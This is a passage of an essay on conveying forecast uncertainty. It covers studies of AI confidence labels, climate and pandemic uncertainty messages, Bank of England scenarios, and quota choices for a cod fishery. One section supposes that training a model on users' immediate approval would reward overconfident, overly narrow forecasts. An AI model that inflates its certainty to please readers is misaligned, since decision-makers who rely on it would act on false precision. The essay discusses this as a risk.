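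Under this rule, it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100, so answering was sensible given what they believed. Believing the AI was a mistake, but it may have been a reasonable one, because nobody had told them its advice was bad and several leading models often got most of these questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues argue, however, that deferring to advice this bad can't count as sensible delegation. The experiments show how much harm a confident wrong answer can do, but they don't show that people rely on AI too much in general, because the researchers acknowledge they haven't tested advice that is usually correct.

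The AI in these experiments hardly ever admitted ignorance. If it had said "I don't know" about the turtle, more participants might have done the same, but the study didn't test this. The question matters for the cod in 2031 because a system that invents a percentage may keep the manager from recognising that nobody has a good estimate.

### Confidence labels

Developers could attach a confidence label to each answer. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and one gave a starting dose five times too high. About 4,100 of the participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

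On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. The arbitrary confidence labels therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect. Someone who took the labels "85%" and "30%" literally would have rated the two answers much further apart.

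The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator no longer affected trust in the chatbot, while correctness had a very large effect. This is to be expected, because people who already know whether an answer is right have little use for a hint. With a five-year forecast, however, the manager has to decide long before the outcome is known, so the first impression may be the only one that affects the decision. The eventual outcome won't show whether a 30% forecast was right, though people may well treat it as if it did.

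Trust fell more among people who had seen a high-confidence label than among those who had seen a low-confidence one, perhaps partly because it had started higher. Warren and colleagues suggest that conservative labels may be preferable, since people resent a confident answer that proves wrong more than a hesitant one that proves right. Such labels may help a chatbot's reputation, but an understated probability is still wrong. A system that reports 80% confidence that the cod are safe when the evidence supports 97% could lead the manager to close a fishery unnecessarily.

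In interviews, eight AI users interpreted a confidence percentage in several ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. In a forecast, "30%" could also be read as the chance of the event itself.

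Other experiments also found that people become more confident when an AI system is more confident, without judging its answers any better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was fairly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Explaining the uncertainty did not change their confidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without helping them detect errors. Another display, which attached uncertainty to the relations stated in an answer, led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches.

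Checking an answer seems to help readers more than a warning does. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot gave 477 people false health information. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. A small warning icon did not reduce their trust. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button to verify the answer, though where clicking was optional, these people may have been more sceptical to begin with. A button can't verify a forecast for 2031, but it could show the manager the government's assessment or the system's past record.

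### Sea-level rise and storm surges

The closest test of the cod answer is a 2013 survey experiment on predictions about sea level. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) reports how a representative sample of 1,174 American adults reacted to different versions of the same prediction.

In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe explains why she and her colleagues thought a range might be more credible than a single figure. People who hear a forecast of 67°F already expect the real temperature to be somewhat higher or lower. Psychologists, however, had found that people are more persuasive when they sound confident, and historians had argued that a few scientists delayed public concern about global warming by calling the science uncertain.

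Each participant read one of three predictions for the next hundred years. The first was that the sea would rise about 4 feet. The second added a worst case of 7 feet, and the third added both that worst case and a best case of 1 foot. Half of the participants also read a statement about storms. According to Giesbrecht's *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*, the statement said that storms would become more intense, with surges as high as 20 feet that would suddenly flood cities, and that surges could worsen the effects of sea-level rise in unpredictable ways.

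Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility* reports the main results as changes in the share of people with high trust in scientists. Dinerstein (2019) adds in *Reacting to Predictions* that the worst case alone made no difference. The table compares each group with people who read only "about 4 feet".

| Prediction | Without the storm statement | With the storm statement |
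|---|---|---|
| About 4 feet | (comparison group) | No clear change |
| About 4 feet, at most 7 | No clear change | No clear change |
| About 4 feet, between 1 and 7 | 7.9 points higher | 4.9 points lower |

Giving the full range increased trust, and people who read it also considered sea-level rise a more serious problem. Adding the storm statement removed the gain. According to Stanford University, these findings held regardless of education or political party.

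If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 196 people. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two groups of that size by up to about 5 points. The 4.9-point drop below the comparison group could easily be noise, and the 7.9-point gain is not overwhelming evidence. The 12.8-point difference between the two groups that read the full range is stronger evidence. The researchers' own tests may have been more sensitive than this rough calculation. The safest conclusion is that the storm statement cancelled the benefit of the range. It is much less certain that the statement left trust lower than a single figure would have.

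It is also unclear which part of the storm statement lowered trust. The statement admitted that something was unpredictable, but it also made a new claim about storms and described a frightening flood. If the flood alone had put people off, trust should also have fallen in the other two groups, but it did not. Giesbrecht reports that the researchers suggest the statement drew attention to the worst case. This fits the finding that a worst case without a best case did not increase trust. People may have liked the full range because it seemed balanced, and the storm statement may have made it seem less so by mentioning only ways for things to get worse.

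If so, an open-ended statement that allowed for both better and worse outcomes might reduce trust less. For the cod, the system could say that capelin may do better or worse than the forecast assumes, and that nobody can yet say by how much. Howe and colleagues did not test such a statement.

The researchers called the uncertainty about storm surges "irreducible", but it was closer to deep uncertainty, because scientists could not put limits on the surges' effects. The range of 1 to 7 feet did set limits, yet it probably also includes a good deal of uncertainty that no data collected today could remove, such as how much people will choose to emit in 2080. A forecaster who says "there is a 30% chance, and another survey would hardly change it" is describing irreducible uncertainty with a definite size. The experiment gives no reason to think that such a statement would reduce trust.

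Howe advised scientists to consider highlighting uncertainty that has predictable bounds, without overwhelming the public with factors that nobody can quantify. That is reasonable as advice about emphasis. But the statement about storms, which lowered trust, was also the one that a town planning a sea wall would most need to read. If scientists left the storms out altogether, the town might read "as much as 7 feet" and build a 7-foot wall, which a 20-foot surge would overwhelm.

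### Later tests during the pandemic

Nobody seems to have repeated Howe and colleagues' experiment directly, either with scientists or with an AI system as the source. This is a reason for some caution, especially as *Does "When" Really Feel More Certain than "If"?* (2019) reports two failed attempts to reproduce another effect of how climate projections are worded. According to *Communicating projection uncertainty and ambiguity in sea level assessment*, research evaluating ways to communicate uncertainty about sea level is limited and unsystematic.

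*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a May 2020 experiment that tested similar messages with real forecasts from the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers showed 2,309 people in the United Kingdom an estimate of daily deaths, either for the past week or for the coming one. The forecast was about 591 deaths a day. Some people saw only this number, some also saw a range of 371 to 1,081, and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

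Across both kinds of estimate, people rated the number's trustworthiness at 4.12 out of 7 when it appeared alone, 4.23 with a range and 3.76 with the vague statement. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. None of the messages affected trust in the people who had produced the number.

This result agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that uncertainty with limits reduces trust less than uncertainty without them. But the range did not increase trust this time, and the vague statement differed from the one about storms because it gave no cause and described no disaster. The study also never combined a range with an open-ended statement, the combination that mattered in the sea-level experiment.

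The range may have been harmless partly because readers ignored it. Its top was almost three times its bottom, yet people who saw it rated the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw only 591 did (3.94 and 3.99 out of 7). Perhaps readers already assumed that a forecast of deaths could be that far off. Kerr and colleagues did not ask people for their own ranges, so the study can't show whether the published range improved anyone's understanding.

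In a larger experiment, the same researchers showed 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate of how many older people with COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7, and the vague statement lowered it by 0.26. The vague statement also slightly reduced trust in the source. These effects are probably small enough for an honest communicator to accept.

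Other evidence is mixed. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), which covers five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, reports that emphasising uncertainty in COVID-19 projections can erode trust in some contexts. *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications* reports that most people surveyed preferred open communication about scientific uncertainty, although their stated preferences may not match their reactions. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports little sign that people's existing views on subjects such as global warming and immigration changed their response to uncertainty. This slightly eases the concern that opponents will exploit admissions of uncertainty, but the experiments concerned present facts, and the paper acknowledges that people may find uncertainty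 about the future harder.

### When losing trust is the right result

Readers may lose trust in a good forecast when it admits uncertainty, and a confident tone may lead them to trust a bad one. Suppose again that closing the cod fishery costs $20 million, and that leaving it open costs $100 million if the stock falls below its limit. If the true risk is 30%, a manager who believes the forecast closes the fishery. If an open-ended caveat leads the manager to ignore the forecast and rely on a hunch of 10%, the fishery stays open at an expected cost of $30 million, which is $10 million more than closing it.

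Now suppose the system has no sound basis for a forecast but confidently forecasts a 10% risk when the true risk is still 30%. A manager who trusts the forecast makes the same $10 million mistake. Researchers who measured only trust would count this case as a success and the first as a failure.

The timing of most of these studies also favours confident answers, because they questioned people a few minutes after they had read a message, before any forecast could fail. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* reports that playing down uncertainty can raise support in the short term, but the benefit may shrink, or trust may even fall, when the projections change. The fishery manager may not discover for years that a forecast was overconfident. Developers who train a model on users' immediate approval could therefore reward overconfidence for a long time before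 anyone complains.

According to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, readers may respond better to advice with a narrow range than to advice with a wide one. Language models' ranges are already too narrow in most tests, so training them to please readers could narrow them further.

These studies leave a large gap in the evidence about AI forecasts. Those that used AI mostly asked for facts, such as film details, exam answers and drug doses, which a reader only has to judge as right or wrong. Someone who reads a 30% forecast has to understand that the probability is near 30%, know how easily new evidence could change it, and act accordingly. Howe et al. and Kerr et al. did use forecasts, but they measured trust and acceptance, and the forecasts came from human scientists. None of the experiments compared a 30% forecast that reflects chance with one that reflects ignorance.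 Most participants were members of the public with little or nothing at stake, and a fishery manager who reads stock assessments every year might react quite differently.

Simulated fisheries could help fill this gap. Researchers could calculate the true risk by running a simulation many times. They could give managers the same forecast with different caveats and ask each manager to estimate the risk and set a catch limit. They could then measure how far each caveat moved the managers' estimates towards or away from the true risk, and the losses from their decisions.

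## Scenarios when probabilities cannot be justified

Nobody can calculate the true risk to the cod of Subdivision 3Ps, as researchers can for a simulated fishery. Canadian government scientists declined to project the stock several years ahead, but its manager still has to set a quota. When forecasters can't justify a probability, they can instead describe several ways events might unfold and work out what each would mean for the decision.

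### Forecasts, sensitivity tests and scenarios

*Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) defines a scenario as a plausible story about how events could develop. Unlike a forecast, which describes what will probably happen, a scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, and does not by itself imply how likely those assumptions are. The northern cod assessment falls between the two because it assumes a level of catch and a supply of capelin, then gives probabilities for what would follow.

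Dhami and colleagues also distinguish scenarios from sensitivity analysis, in which an economist changes one assumption, such as the oil price in a model of inflation, and runs the model again. In a scenario, the economist might also consider whether workers would respond to a higher oil price by demanding higher wages, which depends partly on how easily they could find other jobs. Scenarios therefore suit complex adaptive systems, where the reaction to a shock can matter more than the shock itself.

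### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecasts as fan charts in 1996. The charts shade the range of likely outcomes, with the darkest band in the middle. According to the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November, inflation should fall in the darkest band 30 times in 100 and somewhere in the fan 90 times in 100.

In 2003, the economist Kenneth Wallis published the first evaluation of the Bank of England's early inflation fan charts. He found that they were well calibrated for the current quarter, but that a year ahead they were too wide and gave too much weight to high inflation. Later charts had the opposite problem when inflation rose above 11% in October 2022 and the Bank's forecast errors were the largest for decades.

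*Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) defends the Bank of England's forecasters. Taylor sits on the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates. He cites the Bank's own evaluation, which attributes much of the error at the peak of inflation to energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine and to other global factors. If the Bank had known those prices in advance, it would have predicted much of the inflation. This is a fair defence of the central line, which assumed a particular path for energy prices, but a weaker defence of the fan around it, because 90% of outcomes should fall inside the fan whatever causes the errors.

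The Bank now sets the width of the fan to match its forecast errors since 2004, excluding those from the pandemic. Like conformal intervals for inflation, the fan will contain 90% of future outcomes only if future errors resemble past ones. Excluding the pandemic means assuming that nothing comparable will happen.

Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and advised the Bank to drop its fan charts and make more use of scenarios. He thought the charts' conceptual foundations were weak and that the public took little notice of them.

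The Bank followed only part of this advice. In October 2025, Dhami and colleagues announced that its quarterly report would include scenarios where appropriate, but would keep a central projection and, for now, the fan charts. The committee would stop tilting the fan to show whether it thought high or low inflation was the greater risk, and would describe this balance in words instead. Taylor regrets some of the criticism of the charts. He thinks they usefully reminded people that a single forecast is fragile, but he accepts that the Bank sometimes got the central forecast and the tilt wrong, and that it mixed statistics from past errors with ad hoc judgement.

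### Three scenarios and no forecast

War with Iran disrupted energy supplies in early 2026, and the price of oil rose from about $64 a barrel to about $100. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April replaced the central projection with three scenarios and did not designate any as central. According to Taylor, the only other break from central projections in recent memory was in May 2020, when the Bank published a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic.

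The scenarios differ in energy prices and in "second-round effects", which occur when workers and firms respond to more expensive energy by raising wages and other prices.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest oil price per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Oil price in mid-2029 | $72 | $81 | $92 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong |
| Highest inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
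| Inflation in the second quarter of 2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in the second quarter of 2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

All three scenarios assume that interest rates follow the path financial markets implied in April. Scenario C therefore shows what would happen if the Bank reacted no more strongly than markets expected, even though the committee thought that such high inflation would probably call for a forceful rise in rates. Someone who read 6.2% as a prediction would overlook this assumption.

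The committee gave no collective probabilities, but its members gave their own rough weights in the minutes in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the governor, put most weight on B and some on C. Dave Ramsden put equal weight on A and B. Megan Greene thought inflation might end up between B and C, while Catherine Mann expected stronger second-round effects than the scenarios allowed for. Eight of the nine members voted to leave interest rates unchanged.

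### The case for a central forecast

In his speech two months later, Taylor argued that scenarios can't replace a central forecast. "Even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there", he said, and the same goes for the central forecast. Bank staff build each scenario by changing a baseline, so an error in the baseline affects every scenario. Households and investors also need some idea of the most likely path, and if the Bank doesn't provide one, markets and commentators will.

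The first of these arguments is weaker than it seems, because the starting point a modeller needs for a scenario doesn't have to be the most likely outcome. A fishery scientist can simulate a shortage of capelin by changing a run that assumes average abundance, without expecting abundance to be average. The argument about readers is stronger, because people who have to sign a contract or take out a mortgage must make a single decision, however many scenarios they are given.

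Taylor estimated the missing forecast by combining market energy prices with the Bank's usual assumption about second-round effects. The resulting inflation path lay between scenarios A and B. He also filled in the other combinations. Three assumptions about energy and three about second-round effects give nine possible scenarios, but the Bank had published only the three in which both get worse together. He argued that this made it difficult to separate the two effects, although the Bank did publish estimates of energy's direct contribution to inflation and of the second-round effects.

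Across all nine scenarios, energy prices accounted for most of the differences during the first year, and second-round effects became important only in the second and third years. A committee that waited for evidence of second-round effects might therefore learn little for a year.

Taylor would keep using scenarios. He suggests having a library of them ready for new shocks, as the European Central Bank does, and publishing some guidance on their probabilities. He also passes on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that when there is an odd number of scenarios, people tend to treat the middle one as the central forecast.

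### What outside economists thought

Much of the immediate reaction was favourable, according to Taylor. Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* reports that former committee members also supported the approach. Continuum Economics asked whether the scenarios were deepening the committee's divisions, but noted that Bernanke's review was partly meant to discourage groupthink.

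Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) is more critical. The investment bank's economist praised the Bank's messages on interest rates, but said that explaining policy in three possible futures instead of one caused "needless confusion". He also thought all three scenarios leaned towards inflation and neglected the risk of a recession. He would have liked one in which inflation follows scenario B for two years while output falls and unemployment rises, pushing inflation well below the 2% target from 2028.

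The complaint about confusion applies to any set of scenarios, but the complaint about recession concerns the choice of these three. The Bank later addressed the complaint about recession by including a "weaker demand" scenario in its November report, with inflation falling to 1.2% by the end of 2028.

Scenarios can also be inconsistent with the Bank's other work. Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions* summarises a *Financial Times* article that applied the Bank's August 2025 estimates of how oil prices affect the economy to the April scenarios. The estimates implied much higher inflation in B, and far lower output in B and C, than the Bank had published. In the published scenarios, annual growth in the second quarter of 2027 was 0.8% in A and B and 0.5% in C, a small difference for such different oil prices. The August estimates may be wrong rather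 than the scenarios, since they were three to four times as large as those of other major central banks. But the Bank had not explained the discrepancy. Such consistency checks are especially valuable because nobody can check a scenario's probability against a single outcome.

### What is the probability of Scenario C?

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for July brought back the central projection, alongside a milder scenario and an adverse one. The Bank then expected inflation to reach 3.2% around the end of the year and then fall. Energy prices rose sharply again, and by November the Bank expected inflation of about 5% in the middle of 2027. That is closest to Scenario C, on which no member had reported putting the most weight in April.

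This doesn't prove that the members' weights were wrong, because unlikely things happen and the 5% is only a forecast. A wide enough fan around Taylor's missing forecast might also have included 5%. But it would not have shown what could cause that outcome, whereas readers of Scenario C knew to watch for a long disruption to energy supplies.

Two later figures seem to imply very different probabilities for Scenario C. Taylor says Bank staff set the scenario's energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile implied by option prices, which suggests about a 5% chance of prices at least that high. *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives Scenario C a weight of about a third.

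Brignone and colleagues at the Bank turned each scenario into a spread of possible inflation rates, then looked for the mixture of the three that best matched UK firms' expectations of inflation a year ahead. The best mixture was nearly two-thirds B, one-third C and almost no A. When they matched expectations of interest rates instead, the mixture was two-fifths C and three-fifths A and B combined.

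The 5% concerns energy prices alone, while the one-third is the weight on a curve centred on Scenario C, one of the curves combined to reproduce firms' views of inflation. The near-zero weight on A is weak evidence of whether the story in A was likely, because A and B give similar inflation a year ahead and the method can hardly distinguish them.

The chance that inflation will follow exactly the path in Scenario C is practically zero. A probability makes sense only for a range of outcomes around that path, such as inflation above 5% in mid-2027. When someone asks an AI system for the probability of a scenario, the system should state which outcomes would count as the scenario coming true.

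Brignone and colleagues use their method mainly to find gaps in scenarios' coverage. By their measure, the three scenarios together covered 99% of the risks in the middle of the firms' distribution and on either side of it. Without scenario C, coverage fell to between 87% and 89%. The method tests scenarios only against what firms already thought possible, so it can't reveal a danger that everyone has overlooked.

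The November report also shows why a fan and a set of scenarios can give different impressions. Its central projection puts inflation at 4.0% at the end of 2027. The adverse scenario is 1.5 percentage points higher, and the weaker demand scenario is 0.4 points lower. The fan around the central projection does not reflect this imbalance, because its shape depends only on past errors.

### Choosing a quota without probabilities

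A manager can compare plans across scenarios without knowing how likely each scenario is. Suppose a cod stock may grow, hold steady or collapse, and that high, middle and low quotas would have the following payoffs, in millions of dollars:

| Quota | Stock grows | Stock holds | Stock collapses | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 6 | −10 | −10 |
| Middle | 7 | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| Low | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

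A very cautious manager might choose the plan whose worst payoff is highest, which is the low quota. This choice depends only on the payoffs in a collapse, even though the low quota earns $6 million less than the high one if the stock grows.

Regret accounts for such missed gains. It is the best payoff available in a scenario minus the plan's payoff in that scenario. If the stock collapses, the best available payoff is 3, so the high quota's regret is 3 − (−10) = 13.

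| Quota | Regret if it grows | Regret if it holds | Regret if it collapses | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Middle | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Low | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The middle quota has the smallest maximum regret. A manager who chose it would be at most $5 million worse off than with the best choice. Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret is known as minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951.

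Minimax regret can be awkward to use because adding an option that the manager would reject can change the choice among the others. Suppose the manager could also close the fishery, with payoffs of 0, 0 and 6. Closure would have a largest regret of 10, so the manager would reject it. But the best payoff in a collapse is now 6 instead of 3, which raises the middle quota's largest regret to 8. The low quota's stays at 6, so the manager should now switch from the middle quota to the low one, even though the payoffs of both are unchanged.

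The choice of scenarios also affects the decision. If the forecaster had left out the one in which the stock grows, the largest regrets would be 13, 5 and 2, and the low quota would rank first. Peel Hunt's complaint that the Bank's scenarios all leaned one way therefore bears on decisions as well as presentation. An AI system that writes only pessimistic scenarios can determine the decision even if it states no probabilities.

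### Searching for the ways a plan can fail

Three scenarios are very few for a system with many moving parts. Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the early 2000s, examines many more. It starts from a plan, not a prediction:

1. Choose a plan and define failure, such as the stock ending below its limit.
2. Simulate the plan under many combinations of assumptions, often thousands, without deciding how likely each one is.
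3. Look for what the failures have in common.
4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, or compare it with other plans, and repeat.

As a much simplified example, suppose a fish stock starts at 2.3 times its limit. Without fishing, it would grow by 10% in an ordinary year and shrink by 30% in a year when capelin are scarce. Fishing removes a further share. The table gives the stock's size after five years as a multiple of the limit.

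| Plan | 1 scarce year | 2 scarce years | 3 scarce years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 10% every year | 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Catch 5% every year | 1.82 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Catch 10%, but nothing in scarce years | 1.61 | 1.13 | 0.79 |

The first plan fails if capelin are scarce in two of the five years, while the other two fail only if capelin are scarce in three. The last plan withstands the same conditions as a steady 5% catch but allows twice the share in ordinary years. It relies on closing the fishery in response to a shortage, so it works only if managers notice in time and fishers comply.

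The manager no longer needs a probability for each possible future, but still has to judge whether three years of scarce capelin in five are plausible enough to guard against. That question is much narrower than what will happen to the cod, and scientists can look for evidence on it, such as records of past capelin shortages. However, the analysis can reveal only failures that the model can produce. If the model leaves out seals, no number of simulations will show that they can ruin the plan.

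The Bank's committee reasoned in a similar way in April, though less formally. According to the minutes, the response should be robust across a range of scenarios. Some members might prefer to raise rates early as insurance, while others might wait for clearer evidence to avoid weakening the economy unnecessarily. The more robust choice depends partly on how quickly interest rates affect inflation. If they work fast, the Bank has time to wait. The November report suggests that when the speed is uncertain, acting early may be more robust. By then energy prices had risen further, and the committee raised rates by a quarter of a point.

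### Readers will supply their own odds

The main objection to scenarios without probabilities is that readers will invent the probabilities anyway. Members of the Bank of England's committee reported weights for them on the day the scenarios appeared. Journalists had to choose which scenario to put first. *Bank of England sounds warning of interest rate hikes ahead* (Kelso, 2026) began with inflation of 6.2% before explaining that this was not a forecast. A reader who stopped after the first sentence might have thought the worst case was the expected one.

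Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, go further and argue that people can't avoid probabilities when they act. In 1954 Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency behaves as if they had probabilities for the possible outcomes and were maximising an average payoff. The fishing quotas show what this means. Let g be the chance that the stock grows and c the chance that it collapses. The average payoffs are

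high: 6 + 4g − 16c

middle: 6 + g − 8c

low: 4 − c.

The low quota has the highest average payoff only if c, the chance of collapse, is greater than (2 + g)/7, which is never less than about 29%. The high quota has the highest average payoff only if c is less than 3g/8. Since g and c can't add up to more than 1, this requires c to be below 3/11, or about 27%. A manager who wants the highest average payoff and chooses the low quota is therefore betting that the chance of collapse is at least about 29%, even if they refuse to name a figure. On this view, a rough probability is better than none, because other people can question it and eventually compare a series of such estimates with what happened.

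Some decision theorists reject Savage's conditions. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for red in the second urn can explain this, since red and black can't both have a chance below 50%. Bayesians call the preference a mistake, but others consider it a reasonable response to not knowing the odds. If it is reasonable, a manager can choose the low quota without believing that collapse has a 29% chance.

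Invented probabilities look just like well-founded ones. If an AI system says there is a 40% chance that the 3Ps cod will recover, a report may quote the figure without the caveats, and the next reader can't tell that it began as a guess. Bailey was cautious for this sort of reason. Morningstar's *Outlook for BoE rates uncertain after "active" hold* reports him as saying that volatility made it harder to predict how likely Scenario C was.

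Often, a forecaster can avoid the dispute by finding out how precise the probability needs to be. If the stock has a 30% chance of growing, the high quota is best when the chance of collapse is below 11%, the low quota when it is above 33%, and the middle quota in between. Experts who put the chance of collapse anywhere from 15% to 30% would all choose the middle quota, so they have no reason to argue about the exact figure. If their estimates range from 20% to 60%, they would disagree about the quota as well, and an average of 40% would hide this.

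The Bayesian case is strongest when the forecaster has some evidence, because even a rough range can then rule out some plans. If the only evidence is a plausible story, an AI system can still report the thresholds of 11% and 33%, because it can calculate them from the payoffs and the assumed chance of growth without claiming to know the chance of collapse.

### Judgements that a percentage doesn't fit

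*Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson et al., 2025) gives a different reason to leave some uncertainty unquantified. The paper is about AI systems that advise doctors, teachers and lawyers. In one example, a patient visits a doctor often, with vague and changing complaints that might be signs of domestic abuse. An AI system can sensibly estimate a 70% chance of a bacterial infection from symptoms and test results. But the doctor also has to decide how to interpret the pattern of visits, what to write in the records and whether asking directly would put the patient in danger.

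Delacroix and colleagues call uncertainty hermeneutic when people can legitimately interpret the same situation in more than one way. Economists have long distinguished risks with calculable probabilities from uncertainties without them, but hermeneutic uncertainty raises the question of whether a probability suits the judgement at all. A number directs a doctor's attention to one variable, while an open question can lead the doctor to notice something else, so an AI system might suggest giving the patient more time to talk. Doctors who see only percentages may gradually lose the skill of noticing such things.

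The paper proposes that professions decide together how AI systems should express these uncertainties. In medicine, doctors, ethicists and patient advocates could agree on when a system should raise the possibility of abuse and how to word it, then revise the rules as they gain experience. For teachers, a system could mark which parts of its feedback on an essay depend on contested cultural interpretations and which concern grammar.

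This argument rests on examples rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show that percentages actually weaken doctors' judgement. The examples also mix questions of fact, such as whether someone is abusing the patient, with questions about what the doctor ought to do. A probability of abuse could be useful if the evidence were good enough. But what the doctor ought to do is not a matter of fact in the same way, and "70% likely to be appropriate" would be a strange answer.

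Whether a cod stock will be below its limit in 2031 has a definite answer once scientists agree on how to measure the stock and where to set the limit, so a forecaster should withhold a probability only for lack of evidence. How much risk to a fishing community is worth taking to protect the stock is a question of values, and the people affected may reasonably disagree about it even if they accept the same forecast. An AI system that gave a probability that a particular quota is "right" would conceal that disagreement.

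### Scenarios from a language model

A language model can write three scenarios for a fish stock in seconds. They will probably read well, but good prose is weak evidence that they cover the important possibilities. When researchers asked models for ranges, the ranges were usually too narrow or in the wrong place, and scenarios from the same models might have similar faults. A vivid scenario can also make an outcome seem more likely than it is.

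Simulations would allow a fairly direct test. A researcher could give a model a description of a simulated fishery, ask for three scenarios, then run the simulation a thousand times and count the outcomes that were far from all three. The researcher should also separately count the runs in which a plan fails. In the capelin example, three scenarios with no more than one scarce year each would cover many of the likely outcomes, but a manager who relied on them would not learn that catching 10% every year fails after two scarce years.
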